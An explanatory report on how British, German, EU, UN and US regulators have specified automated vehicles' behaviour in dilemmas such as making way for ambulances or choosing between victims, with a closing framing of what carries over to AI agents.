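# How vehicle regulators specified the behaviour of automated driving, and what carries over to AI agents

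## Automated driving and the ways to regulate a machine's choices

Automated driving means a vehicle's own hardware and software do all of the driving for a sustained period. Such a vehicle meets situations that traffic law has always left to a person's judgement. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind an automated vehicle in a narrow, blocked street, and the vehicle can let it past only by mounting the kerb. A human driver would probably check for pedestrians and creep onto the pavement. The automated vehicle will do this only if its developer has provided for it, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether it may.

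British law is awkward for that person. Under rule 219 of the Highway Code, the official guide to road rules, drivers should make way for emergency vehicles but "avoid mounting the kerb". The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive on a footpath, with an exception for saving life, putting out a fire or meeting a similar emergency. An older statute for England, the Highway Act 1835, forbids wilfully driving a carriage on a footpath and contains no explicit exception. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (together, the Law Commissions) reviewed these provisions in a 2018 consultation paper and found very little case law on the emergency exception, mainly because prosecutors use their discretion about which cases to bring. That discretion works well enough for individual drivers, but a developer who programs a whole fleet to break the letter of a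 statute can't comfortably rely on it. The consultation also showed no consensus on what the vehicle should do. According to the Law Commissions' analysis of the responses, *Automated Vehicles* (2019), 70 of the 124 people and organisations that answered the question would let it mount the pavement for an ambulance.

By 2026 the problem had become practical in American cities. Waymo, which runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis in the United States, was operating in 11 of them by July, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). That month the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, wrote to developers that driverless vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and "blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters". NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes "are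 not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", as quoted in The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

The developer needs a behaviour specification, which states what a machine must, may or must not do in given situations. A regulator can write it, or the developer can write it and the regulator can check the result.

### Levels, domains and the safe stop

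Most discussion of these vehicles uses a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. Levels 2 to 5 are the ones that matter for regulating a machine's choices.

| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | What happens when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The human driver, all the time | The human is already responsible and corrects it |
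| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | The system asks a human to take over, and safety may depend on a response |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, under set conditions | The system brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | As at Level 4 |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 vehicle can steer, accelerate and brake, but it cannot respond to everything on the road, so the human is still the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task for a sustained period. That task includes steering, controlling speed, and noticing and reacting to other road users. It excludes many of a driver's legal duties, such as holding insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts.

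An ADS works within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. The Law Commissions' final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), gives as examples a place such as Milton Keynes, a type of road such as a motorway, daylight, speeds under 60 km/h and the absence of snow. One vehicle may have several features with different ODDs, perhaps one for motorways and another for parking itself. A developer can also avoid deciding how a car should handle a situation by excluding that situation from the ODD. Volvo told the Law Commissions that if a car cannot resolve the conflicts that might arise on a pavement, the pavement should not be in its ODD. This keeps pedestrians safe from the car, but it also means the car cannot mount the pavement to let an ambulance pass.

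Vehicles often leave their domains, for example when the motorway ends or it starts to snow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an explainer from the American car industry, describes a Level 3 feature for dense, slow traffic on divided highways. When the traffic clears, the feature alerts the driver in time for the driver to resume driving. British and UN documents call this alert a transition demand, and British law calls the person who must be ready for it the user-in-charge. At Level 4, nobody needs to respond. If the trip cannot continue, the ADS brings the vehicle to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. This is the standard fallback for automated vehicles, and it works well for most failures, but it does not help the ambulance crew, who cannot get past a stationary vehicle in a narrow street.

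Regulators can use SAE's vocabulary more safely than its levels. A level records what the designer intended, and SAE accepts that no complete set of tests can verify it. The Law Commissions also found that people in the field disagreed about what each level covered, so the Commissions chose not to tie their recommendations to a level. Instead, they proposed their own legal test of whether the vehicle can drive safely and legally even if nobody is monitoring it.

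### Rules, standards and process duties

Regulators have three ways to govern how an automated vehicle responds to an ambulance, and by late 2026 each was in use or in preparation in at least one jurisdiction.

A rule specifies in advance which act is required or forbidden. For example, California will penalise robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Anyone can check whether a company has broken this rule by timing how long its vehicle was in the way.

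A standard is a general test applied case by case. In *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), its guidance for driverless vehicle pilots, the British government expects vehicles to "react appropriately" to emergency vehicles, in line with existing traffic rules. The appropriate reaction will depend on the street and on who is standing on the pavement.

A process duty requires the maker to manage and document the risk without prescribing what the machine does. A company can meet such a duty in any way it can justify. For example, new Texas regulations will require operators to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

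Regulators usually combine these approaches. Under the British guidance, officials judge how the vehicle reacts to emergency vehicles as part of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A standard sets what the vehicle should achieve, and a process duty requires the developer to show how. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the first UN regulation for fully driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, also relies on a safety case, together with a safety management system inside the company.

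A speed limit is about as clear as traffic law gets, but it still leaves a lot for programmers to decide before a computer can follow it. In an American experiment that the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart described in 2018, L. A. Shay and colleagues had a person drive at the speed limit for just over an hour while an onboard computer recorded the speed. They then gave the data to 52 programmers and asked each to write code that counted the speeding violations. The counts ranged from 0 to 932. Some of the spread arose because some programmers were told to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. But many of the differences came from how much tolerance the programmers allowed and where they decided one offence ended and the next began.

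Traffic law is full of gaps like this, which human drivers and police officers fill with common sense. FiveAI, a British developer, wanted to close them with a "Digital Highway Code", a complete, machine-readable set of traffic rules that would include the exceptions, such as when a vehicle may mount a pavement. The Law Commissions accepted that such a code might be desirable but thought it would be extremely difficult to produce.

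Standards avoid the problem, but a developer may learn what "appropriately" meant only after an incident, when an official or a court applies the word to a decision the developer made a year earlier. Process duties can instead leave the original question unanswered, because two companies could document opposite policies on the kerb, each with good evidence, and both could pass.

### The trolley problem

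In a harder version of the kerb case, which has attracted far more public attention, a child runs into the road too close for the vehicle to brake in time, and the pavement alongside looks empty. The Law Commissions thought that no prosecutor would charge a human driver for swerving onto the pavement, and that failing to swerve could amount to careless or dangerous driving. Some developers nevertheless wanted vehicles to brake and never leave the road, because a swerve could hit pedestrians the sensors had missed.

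If a person were standing on that pavement, the case would resemble the trolley problem, a thought experiment introduced by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five people on the track. Someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think diverting the tram is permissible, but many of them reject other ways of killing one to save five, such as pushing a bystander into its path. Philosophers still disagree about what explains the difference.

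The puzzle entered the debate about automated vehicles because developers decide months ahead how every vehicle in a fleet will respond in an emergency. A human driver has only a fraction of a second, and nobody treats the result as a considered view about whose life matters more. One developer told the Law Commissions that a vehicle has to weigh the "costs" of its options, and that the cost of hitting a human would usually be "astronomical" compared with that of leaving the road. Somebody has to set these costs, so it is reasonable to ask who authorised them.

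Official bodies disagreed about whether they should address the ethics of automated driving. Under their terms of reference, the Law Commissions were not to judge between ethical approaches, which they regarded as a matter for politics. The US Department of Transportation's 2016 *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview* included ethics, described as how vehicles deal with "conflict dilemmas on the road", in a list of 15 topics that companies should document. Germany went furthest by passing legislation on the subject.

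The ambulance case is probably a better test of a regulator than trolley cases are. Trolley cases require information about who will die under each option, which a vehicle's sensors will rarely provide. The ambulance case is common and nobody has to be hurt in it, yet it still has no settled answer.

### Who has the power to decide

Road law has traditionally treated vehicle design separately from driver behaviour. An ADS involves both, because it is equipment in a vehicle and also determines how the vehicle behaves. The Law Commissions saw this as the reason existing institutions are poorly suited to it, and the difficulty arises in a different place in each regulatory system.

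The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes technical requirements for vehicles. Another UNECE working party deals with road safety under the international conventions on road traffic. Neither can impose its texts on a country that has not joined the relevant treaty. Electric Autonomy's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes two routes for adopting the June 2026 regulation. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a car that one party approves can be sold in the others without further checks. A companion agreement from 1998 sets shared technical standards without that automatic recognition. The United States, China and Canada used the 1998 agreement, and Canada must now work towards a national safety standard based on the UN text.

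The 1958 system relies on type approval. Before a model goes on sale, a public authority has samples tested and checks that the maker can keep producing vehicles that match them. Germany legislates within this system. The EU is a party to the UN agreements, as the Council of the EU notes, and most technical requirements for cars are set at the European and UN levels. The German parliament controls national traffic law, including the duties of the people involved. In December 2021, for example, Germany's approval authority, the KBA, approved a Mercedes system that keeps a car in its lane on congested motorways. This was the first approval anywhere under a 2020 UN regulation, which covered the equipment but left each country to decide the civil and criminal consequences of using it.

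In Britain, the Law Commissions did most of the thinking on how to regulate automated vehicles. They were set up in 1965 to promote law reform, and they can recommend laws but not enact them. They ran three consultations between 2018 and 2020, received 404 written responses and made 75 recommendations in 2022. Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which will come fully into force from late 2027. Until then, companies can run driverless pilots under special orders from the transport secretary.

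The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards through investigations and recalls. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation raised the possibility of approval before sale and acknowledged that this would depart from self-certification. Power is also split between the federal government and the states. NHTSA sets safety standards for new vehicles and deals with defects, while the states license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and regulate insurance and liability. This division worked while the driver was a person. When a driverless taxi blocks an ambulance, NHTSA can treat the failure as a vehicle defect and Texas or California can treat it as misconduct by the operator, and both were happening in the summer of 2026.

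### From vehicles to AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that carries out varied tasks for a user by acting through software, such as by sending messages, making purchases or changing code. Unlike the maker of an automated driving system, the agent's developer cannot list in advance the conditions in which it will work, because it has no fixed field of use.

AI agents still raise the questions that vehicle regulators had to settle. How much of the machine's behaviour should the law specify, and how much should it leave to the developer? What can it reasonably require of the human supervisor? Who is responsible when something goes wrong? Germany, Britain, UNECE and NHTSA gave different answers, but the machines they regulated all had a defined operating domain, a body of traffic law and the option of stopping at the side of the road. Which of those answers would still work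 for an agent that may have none of these?

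## Germany: limits on the machine's choices written into statute

In 2021, Germany became the first country to legislate on what a driverless vehicle must do when it cannot avoid hurting someone. The clauses, which parliament added to the Road Traffic Act, are short and mainly set limits. A developer may not rank human life below property, or one person's life below another's because of their personal characteristics. Most of their content came from an ethics commission's 2017 report.

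One reason to settle such choices by law is that developers would otherwise make them for whole fleets, affecting pedestrians who never bought the car and had no say. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to favour their customers. A Mercedes representative once said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first, a policy that many buyers would probably like but few pedestrians would accept. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) argues that companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide such questions where ethics gives no clear answer, and that the public sector should decide them instead. Lütge had served on the ethics commission.

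European human rights law supports the same conclusion. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life and obliges states to take reasonable precautions, such as blood alcohol limits for drivers, against lethal dangers they know about. A government that expects vehicles to choose between victims can't easily treat the choice as a private matter. Germany also had a more practical reason to act, the lack of harmonised international rules, which the government cited in the bill it sent to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 2021.

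### Twenty rules from an ethics commission

In 2016 the federal transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other 13 members came from philosophy, law, engineering and industry, and included a Catholic bishop, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017 in the ministry's report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. The government adopted an action plan to implement the rules that August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

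Fifteen of the rules are about matters other than how a vehicle should handle harm.

| Rules | Subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 6 | Personal freedom | Introducing automated driving may be an ethical duty if it prevents harm, but a law forcing people to use it is questionable |
| 3, 12 | Public control | The state licenses and monitors the systems, and an independent body reviews guidance on how to program them |
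| 10, 11 | Responsibility | Accountability moves from the motorist towards makers, operators and public bodies, and makers must keep improving vehicles they have already delivered |
| 13, 14, 15 | Data and security | Central control of all traffic is questionable unless it rules out total surveillance, systems must withstand attack, and vehicle keepers and users decide who gets their data |
| 16, 17, 19 | Handover | It must always be clear who is driving, abrupt handovers should almost never happen, and in an emergency the vehicle reaches a safe condition without human help |
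| 18, 20 | Learning | Self-learning systems must meet the safety requirements, and driving lessons should cover automated vehicles |

The rest concern harm. Rule 2 allows the technology only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the Commission called "a positive balance of risks". Under rule 3, technically unavoidable risks do not rule it out if the balance is positive. Because the comparison is between totals, a regulator could approve a system that kills some people who would have survived with a human driver, provided that it prevents a larger number of other deaths.

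Under Rule 5, developers should use every available means to keep the vehicle from getting into a dilemma, including better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people at risk, and limits on where the vehicle drives. The vehicle should also drive defensively and anticipate trouble. This rule probably affects safety more than any of the others, since a car that slows down beside a row of parked vans has more room to stop if a child steps out.

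If harm is unavoidable, rule 7 requires the system to accept damage to animals or property where this prevents injury to a person. The Commission knew that damage to property can also hurt people, for example if a road tanker is hit and spills oil, or if a city's power grid collapses. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases, while a more refined assessment of consequences was not yet feasible. This is a clear defence of rules over standards, since the Commission knowingly accepted that the rule would sometimes give the wrong result.

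The Commission refused to make the same trade-off between one human life and another. Under rule 8, such decisions depend on the actual situation, including how the people in it behave, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". The Commission drew on German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court decides this afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the Commission doubted that anyone could turn such verdicts into instructions written in advance.

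The Commission gave the example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff and die, or drive on and risk killing the children. In an automated car, a programmer has already made that choice, and even if it is the right one, somebody else has decided whether the occupant dies. The Commission thought this hard to reconcile with personal autonomy, and it was equally worried about the state prescribing the "correct" ethical choice. Its objection therefore applies to a parliament as well as to a car company, and it is the best argument in the report against legislating.

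Rule 9 nevertheless bans any distinction by personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also bans offsetting victims against one another, although "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Finally, people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who don't. The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries are hard to reconcile, and the Commission's attempt to do so draws on a case about a hijacked plane.

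### Human dignity and the hijacked plane

Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes human dignity inviolable. On 15 February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. The court reasoned that by killing the passengers to save others, the state would reduce innocent people to instruments and deny their status as persons in their own right, even if more people might otherwise die on the ground. The BMVI report notes that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position, but concludes that lawmakers should observe it.

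The ban on using personal features to choose between people is fairly easy to justify. A law that let a car prefer a child to a pensioner, or a healthy person to a sick one, would value somebody's life less because of who that person is. Whether a car may choose by the number of people saved is a harder question, because a program that saves five people instead of one need not value any of the six less than the others.

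The Commission distinguished the car from the plane because the air force knows who is on board when it fires, whereas nobody knows who the victims will be when a developer writes the code. If the code lowers the risk to every road user equally, then when it was written it was in the interest even of the people it later kills. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which makes everyone safer but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

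For example, suppose six people know that five of them will be in the path of a car and one beside it, but don't know who will be where. Each has a five in six chance of dying if the car keeps to its course and a one in six chance if it steers aside, so all six have the same reason to want a car that steers aside.

However, the argument fails if people do not share the risk equally. Suppose cyclists usually ride alone and cars usually carry several people. A program that minimises the number of victims would then shift danger from car occupants to cyclists, which would not be in the cyclists' interest. Whether such a program meets the Commission's own condition therefore depends partly on who gets hurt in traffic and how, which takes data to establish.

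The Commission concluded that programming to minimise the number of victims "could thus be justified" without breaching Article 1(1). But it refused to infer that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. It said the answer might be different if several people are already in imminent danger and the only issue is how many of them survive. It reached no consensus on this and recommended further study.

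### Section 1e, clause by clause

The amended Road Traffic Act, often called the Autonomous Driving Act, took effect in July 2021. It covers vehicles that drive without a human driver in operating areas that a state authority has approved, which corresponds to Level 4. Section 1e(2) lists what the vehicle's equipment must be able to do. It requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions.

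The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. This makes the purpose behind rules 2 and 5 a legal duty, but a vague one. It sets no figure and makes no comparison with a human driver. It also doesn't specify how to measure harm, so a developer could read it as an instruction to minimise the number of people hurt or simply to brake hard.

If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. A "legal interest" in German law is something the law protects, such as life, health or property. The clause is similar to rule 7, but rule 7 puts preventing any personal injury above property and animals, while the statute fixes only the top of the ranking. A developer must therefore decide how a minor injury compares with, say, the destruction of a building. Common sense will settle most such comparisons,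 but the developer still has to build the answers into the system.

If the system cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not apply any further weighting by personal characteristics. This clause comes from rule 9 but omits the rule's list of characteristics. The Library of Congress's summary of the Act, *Germany*, gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples, but the Act itself gives none. Kriebitz and colleagues criticise the wording. On their reading, it doesn't settle whether a car may hit a jaywalker rather than someone crossing lawfully, and they doubt that obeying the law is a personal characteristic in the way that age or ethnicity is.

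Even so, this is the most usable of the three requirements. An engineer can comply by keeping age and sex out of the part of the software that chooses between collisions, and an inspector can check whether they appear there. Checking is harder if the software learned its behaviour from data, because it may treat groups differently without anyone having programmed it to. The clause applies only when lives are already at stake. In ordinary driving, a car may still give children more room because they are more likely to run into the road.

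Section 1e deals separately with situations like the ambulance in the narrow street. The vehicle must obey traffic law by itself. If it could continue only by breaking that law, it must stop safely, turn on its hazard lights and propose possible manoeuvres to the Technical Supervision, the person who can approve them remotely. It must refuse any instruction that would endanger someone. This procedure spares the developer from having to program an illegal act, but if letting the ambulance past would mean breaking a traffic rule, the ambulance has to wait for that person's reply.

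### One person or five

German law does not settle whether a driverless car that can no longer stop should steer towards one person at the side if that is the only way to miss five people in front of it. Parliament adopted rule 9's ban on distinguishing between people by personal features, but left out its ban on offsetting victims against one another. It also did not require the car to save the larger group. A 2022 decree that fills in the technical details did not resolve the question.

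A developer could therefore program the car to keep going, to steer towards the one person or to choose at random. None of these options weighs personal characteristics, and all are compatible with putting human life above property. The duty to reduce harm seems to favour steering, but most German constitutional scholars read Article 1(1) as a strict ban on offsetting lives, and Kriebitz and colleagues find it plausible that the Act follows the same view. A cautious company would probably avoid being the first to test this in court.

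Critics of the Act object that if it leaves the car's choice open, the manufacturer will make that choice instead. Keeping to the course would always sacrifice the larger group, and choosing at random would lead to more deaths over the years than saving the larger group. A state with a duty to protect life would have to justify either result, so on this view parliament has left private companies the decision it meant to take from them.

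The same critics think the hijacked plane is a poor guide. Shooting down an airliner deliberately kills the passengers, with almost no chance that any survive. A car that changes course compares probabilities, because it cannot predict for certain whether it will hit the person at the side or whether that person would survive. Road users also share a danger in a way that airline passengers and people in a stadium don't. Before knowing which group they would be in, they could all agree to a rule that protects the larger one.

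Case law from the European Court of Human Rights gives this some support outside Germany. Some hostages died when Russian forces used gas to end the siege at Moscow's Dubrovka theatre, but the court did not regard the use of the gas itself as a violation of the right to life. An important factor was the hostages' real chance of surviving. The parallel with cars is imperfect because the gas was meant to rescue the same people it endangered. Article 2 of the Convention probably neither forbids nor requires a car to save the larger group.

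Parliament's restraint is still defensible, mainly because of the limits on what cars can perceive. The Commission acknowledged in 2017 that no system had the information to assess an accident's consequences reliably. A legal duty to steer towards the smaller group would apply even when the sensors had miscounted, so a car might swerve into someone to avoid a crowd that didn't exist. A duty to stay on course would avoid that mistake, but the car would then hit the larger group even when the count was right.

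Legislators also had little to gain from hurrying. A commission of 14 experts had failed to agree, and the Constitutional Court might have struck down a statute ordering cars to sacrifice the smaller group, as it had struck down part of the Aviation Security Act. Kriebitz and colleagues, who want a clear rule eventually, accept that the question is not urgent while the vehicles run in a few restricted areas, and expect it to matter more when private owners have them. That has not happened yet. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, found that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached the market on a significant scale. Early in 2026, Mercedes and BMW both announced that they would drop their Level 3 systems, citing high costs and low demand.

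These are good reasons to wait, but they don't justify keeping manufacturers' choices from the public in the meantime. In Rule 12, the Commission wanted the guidance for programming these vehicles to be public and open to independent review. That would let parliament postpone the question of numbers without letting each company answer it in private.

### What millions of people chose

The best-known attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. They built a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked them to choose between two outcomes. The choice might be between killing the car's passengers and killing a group of pedestrians, or between killing the pedestrians in its path and killing others to the side. The researchers varied the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social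 status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were people or pets. More than two million people from over 200 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for humans agrees with rule 7, but rule 9 and German law both forbid favouring the young. Favouring larger groups conflicts with the Commission's ban on offsetting victims, but not with the wording of the statute.

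Critics of the Act cite the experiment's result on numbers as evidence that the public doesn't share German lawyers' strict view of dignity. But the experiment is equally strong evidence against the ban on considering age, which few of these critics want to give up. Anyone who relies on the experiment for numbers has to explain why it doesn't count for age. One possible answer is that everybody could agree in advance to protect the larger group, whereas people who are already old could only lose from a rule that favours the young. This answer is not conclusive, because a young person choosing a rule for a whole lifetime might accept more danger in old age in return for less now.

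The experiment itself also warrants caution. Its participants were volunteers who came to a website, so they did not represent any country's population. They knew exactly who would die under each option, which a car's developer won't know. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries, so laws based on such votes would differ between countries. The main objection is one of principle. Constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities, so a large vote for sacrificing the old looks more like a reason to have rule 9 than to drop it. The findings are more useful as a warning that the public may not readily accept vehicles that follow the law.

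### The European version

In August 2022 the European Commission repeated the German clause of the year before, almost word for word, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets the requirements for approving the automated driving systems of driverless vehicles. If a system cannot avoid a risk to one person's life or another's, it "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". Like the German law, the regulation does not define "personal characteristics".

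The regulation also covers the conflict between people inside and outside the vehicle, which the German statute does not mention. The system must not give protecting life inside the vehicle priority over protecting life outside it. Germany had put the same principle into its 2022 decree six weeks earlier, in response to the Mercedes remark. The rule does not require manufacturers to put passengers last, and the Ethics Commission had likewise rejected any duty on a car's user to die for others.

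Equal treatment doesn't settle the Commission's cliff example, however. If the passenger and each child on the road matter equally, the outcome depends on whether the car may choose based on the number of people at risk, and the European text has no explicit rule on that. It requires the system to "minimise risks to safety of the vehicle occupants and other road users", which might or might not include steering towards the smaller group. An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 had also declined to resolve every dilemma and recommended involving the public.

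One European addition is that the strategy for avoiding collisions should take account of how vulnerable road users are. This makes sense for cyclists, who lack the protection of a car, but it may create a new problem. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young adult to die from the same impact, and a car that allowed for this would come close to weighting people by age.

The regulation applies to only a small market for now. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, it covers automated parking and vehicles in a defined area or on a fixed route. EU approval for driverless vehicles was available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year.

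Germany has since changed its rules on automated driving, but not the dilemma clauses. A 2025 regulation allows a person to drive a vehicle by remote control. On 26 March 2026 the Bundestag passed a wider reform, recorded in the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). The government's main aim for automated driving in that bill was to simplify the statutory name for Level 3 systems. In late May the parliamentary research service still listed the 2021 requirements as current law. In August the government proposed more amendments to the Road Traffic Act in the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), a bill to reduce bureaucracy in transport. These amendments concern licence checks and online vehicle registration, and would not change section 1e.

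## Britain: the standard of a careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general aim that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves ministers to explain what this involves. British law has no equivalent of Germany's dilemma clauses. Parliament chose the general standard after the Law Commissions spent several years asking whether detailed rules would work.

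### The questions of 2018

The Law Commissions published their first consultation in November 2018 and received 178 responses, totalling more than 2,600 pages. Most of the questions were about safety approval and liability. The last chapter asked whether automated vehicles should ever do three things that human drivers sometimes do even though the law forbids or discourages them. It also asked about two ways of checking on developers. The Law Commissions' 2019 analysis reported these results.

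| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May the vehicle mount the pavement? | 124 | 70 would allow it for emergency vehicles, 64 to avoid a collision and 46 to keep traffic moving |
| May it exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances? | 123 | About 60 said never, and a similar number would allow it in some circumstances |
| May it edge through pedestrians, so that anyone who does not move might get hurt? | 125 | About 60 were strongly against and about 30 in favour, mostly with conditions |
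| Should there be audits of the data used to train the software? | 115 | 69 said yes, 6 said no and 40 commented without choosing |
| Should developers have to publish their ethics policies? | 115 | 71 said yes, 11 said no and 33 gave other answers |

The respondents chose to take part, and many were developers, lawyers, insurers and road safety groups, so their answers are better evidence of the arguments being made than of public opinion.

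Most supporters of letting automated vehicles mount the pavement wanted them to have the same options as human drivers. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, pointed out that people already accept a "hierarchy of rules", under which a driver may steer onto an empty footway to avoid a child. The best counterarguments were about swerving at speed. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, argued that on a 30 mph street swerving would very rarely be better than braking, and that the sensors might miss someone coming out of a garden. Hitting the kerb could also burst a tyre. These objections are much weaker when a car creeps onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass. Brake, a road safety charity, opposed all sudden manoeuvres onto pavements but accepted slow ones for emergency vehicles if the developer could show that they were safe. A fairly precise rule for ambulances was therefore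 possible, but it would still have to define a pavement, which some respondents thought was hard to do in a country village.

The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), a charity, made the most thorough case against allowing automated vehicles to speed. Police guidance sets a tolerance of 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. PACTS explained that the tolerance reflects the limited accuracy of enforcement equipment and a policy of concentrating on serious offences, and does not give drivers permission to speed. A manufacturer that deliberately programmed a car to break the limit would also struggle to deny liability after a crash. Transport Systems Catapult expected manufacturers to compete for customers by using the whole tolerance, so that the top of it would become the new limit.

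Many motorists disagreed. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 members of its opinion panel, and 85% would let an automated vehicle exceed the limit for safety, for example to overtake quickly and avoid a collision. Fewer would allow it to prevent sharp braking where the limit drops (75%) or to maintain traffic flow (68%). The case for the safety exception is probably weaker than its popularity suggests, because a well-programmed car should rarely need to speed to avoid danger. Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, made the better argument that differences in speed between vehicles can cause collisions. A car that keeps strictly to the limit among faster human drivers may therefore add to the risk, and its developer can't fix that by programming the car better.

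The question about pedestrians shocked many respondents. Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians interact, nevertheless argued that a vehicle must pose some credible threat to make any progress at all. If a pedestrian knows that a slow car will always stop, she can save a few seconds by crossing in front of it at no risk. She will therefore always go first, and so will everyone behind her. She has a reason to wait only if the chance that the car keeps moving, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the seconds she saves. The chance can be tiny because a collision would do so much harm. Fox expected vehicles to carry out the threat extremely rarely, but he thought that the chance could not be zero and that developers would have to program it in.

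This explains why a car that always gives way might get stuck in a crowd, but it doesn't show that the car must be allowed to injure people. Fox allowed for penalties other than a collision. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, suggested increasingly loud alerts or a spray of water, partly to provoke debate. Pedestrians also can't be sure that a car has detected them, so they have some reason to wait even if it is programmed never to touch anyone. The threat of a collision is also unfair, because it works only on people who can perceive the car and get out of its way. Blind people and wheelchair users would bear more of the risk. It seems sensible to draw the line where Apollo did, between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately making contact, which Apollo thought would probably never be acceptable.

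Fox also argued for auditing training data. Software that predicts how assertively a pedestrian will behave might learn to rely on age, gender or even skin colour. Such predictions could prevent collisions, but they would also be stereotypes. Researchers at the University of York recommended considering the German Ethics Commission's ban on distinguishing between people by personal features. Developers doubted that an audit would find much. One of them, Propelmee, explained that a car may learn from a human's steering corrections, and that these data no longer exist afterwards. The law firm Mills & Reeve proposed testing the finished system on a representative sample of people instead. This is probably the better method, since bias can also come from how people label the data or define success.

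The most practical argument for publishing ethics policies came from Richard Morris of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, who was responding in a personal capacity. He argued that if a developer described in detail how its vehicle should behave in difficult situations, investigators could compare that description with what the vehicle did in a crash. If the vehicle had departed from the policy, the system was probably faulty. If it had followed the policy and the outcome was unacceptable, the developer should change the policy.

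Opponents of publication expected marketing material. Fox mentioned informal conversations with a carmaker that was interested in making its automated vehicles behave in keeping with its assertive and masculine brand. Many respondents, whether or not they favoured publication, wanted the government to set ethical policy so that companies could not compete on it. The Law Commissions found no consensus on audits or ethics policies.

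### Why there is no digital highway code

The consultation also asked how regulators and developers could write road rules precise enough for software. Of the 93 respondents who addressed this, 41 argued for closer collaboration and 4 argued against it. Driverless Futures, a social science project, gave rule 163 of the Highway Code as an example of the difficulty. The rule tells drivers to give vulnerable road users plenty of room when overtaking. An automated vehicle needs a distance in metres, which may vary with the circumstances, and Driverless Futures argued that choosing it requires value judgements.

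The Law Commissions concluded in 2019 that regulators could not write a digital highway code with precise rules for every situation, because nobody can predict every situation. They thought it equally unrealistic to expect developers to prescribe what their systems will do in every scenario. Regulators therefore need another way to judge whether a vehicle drives well enough.

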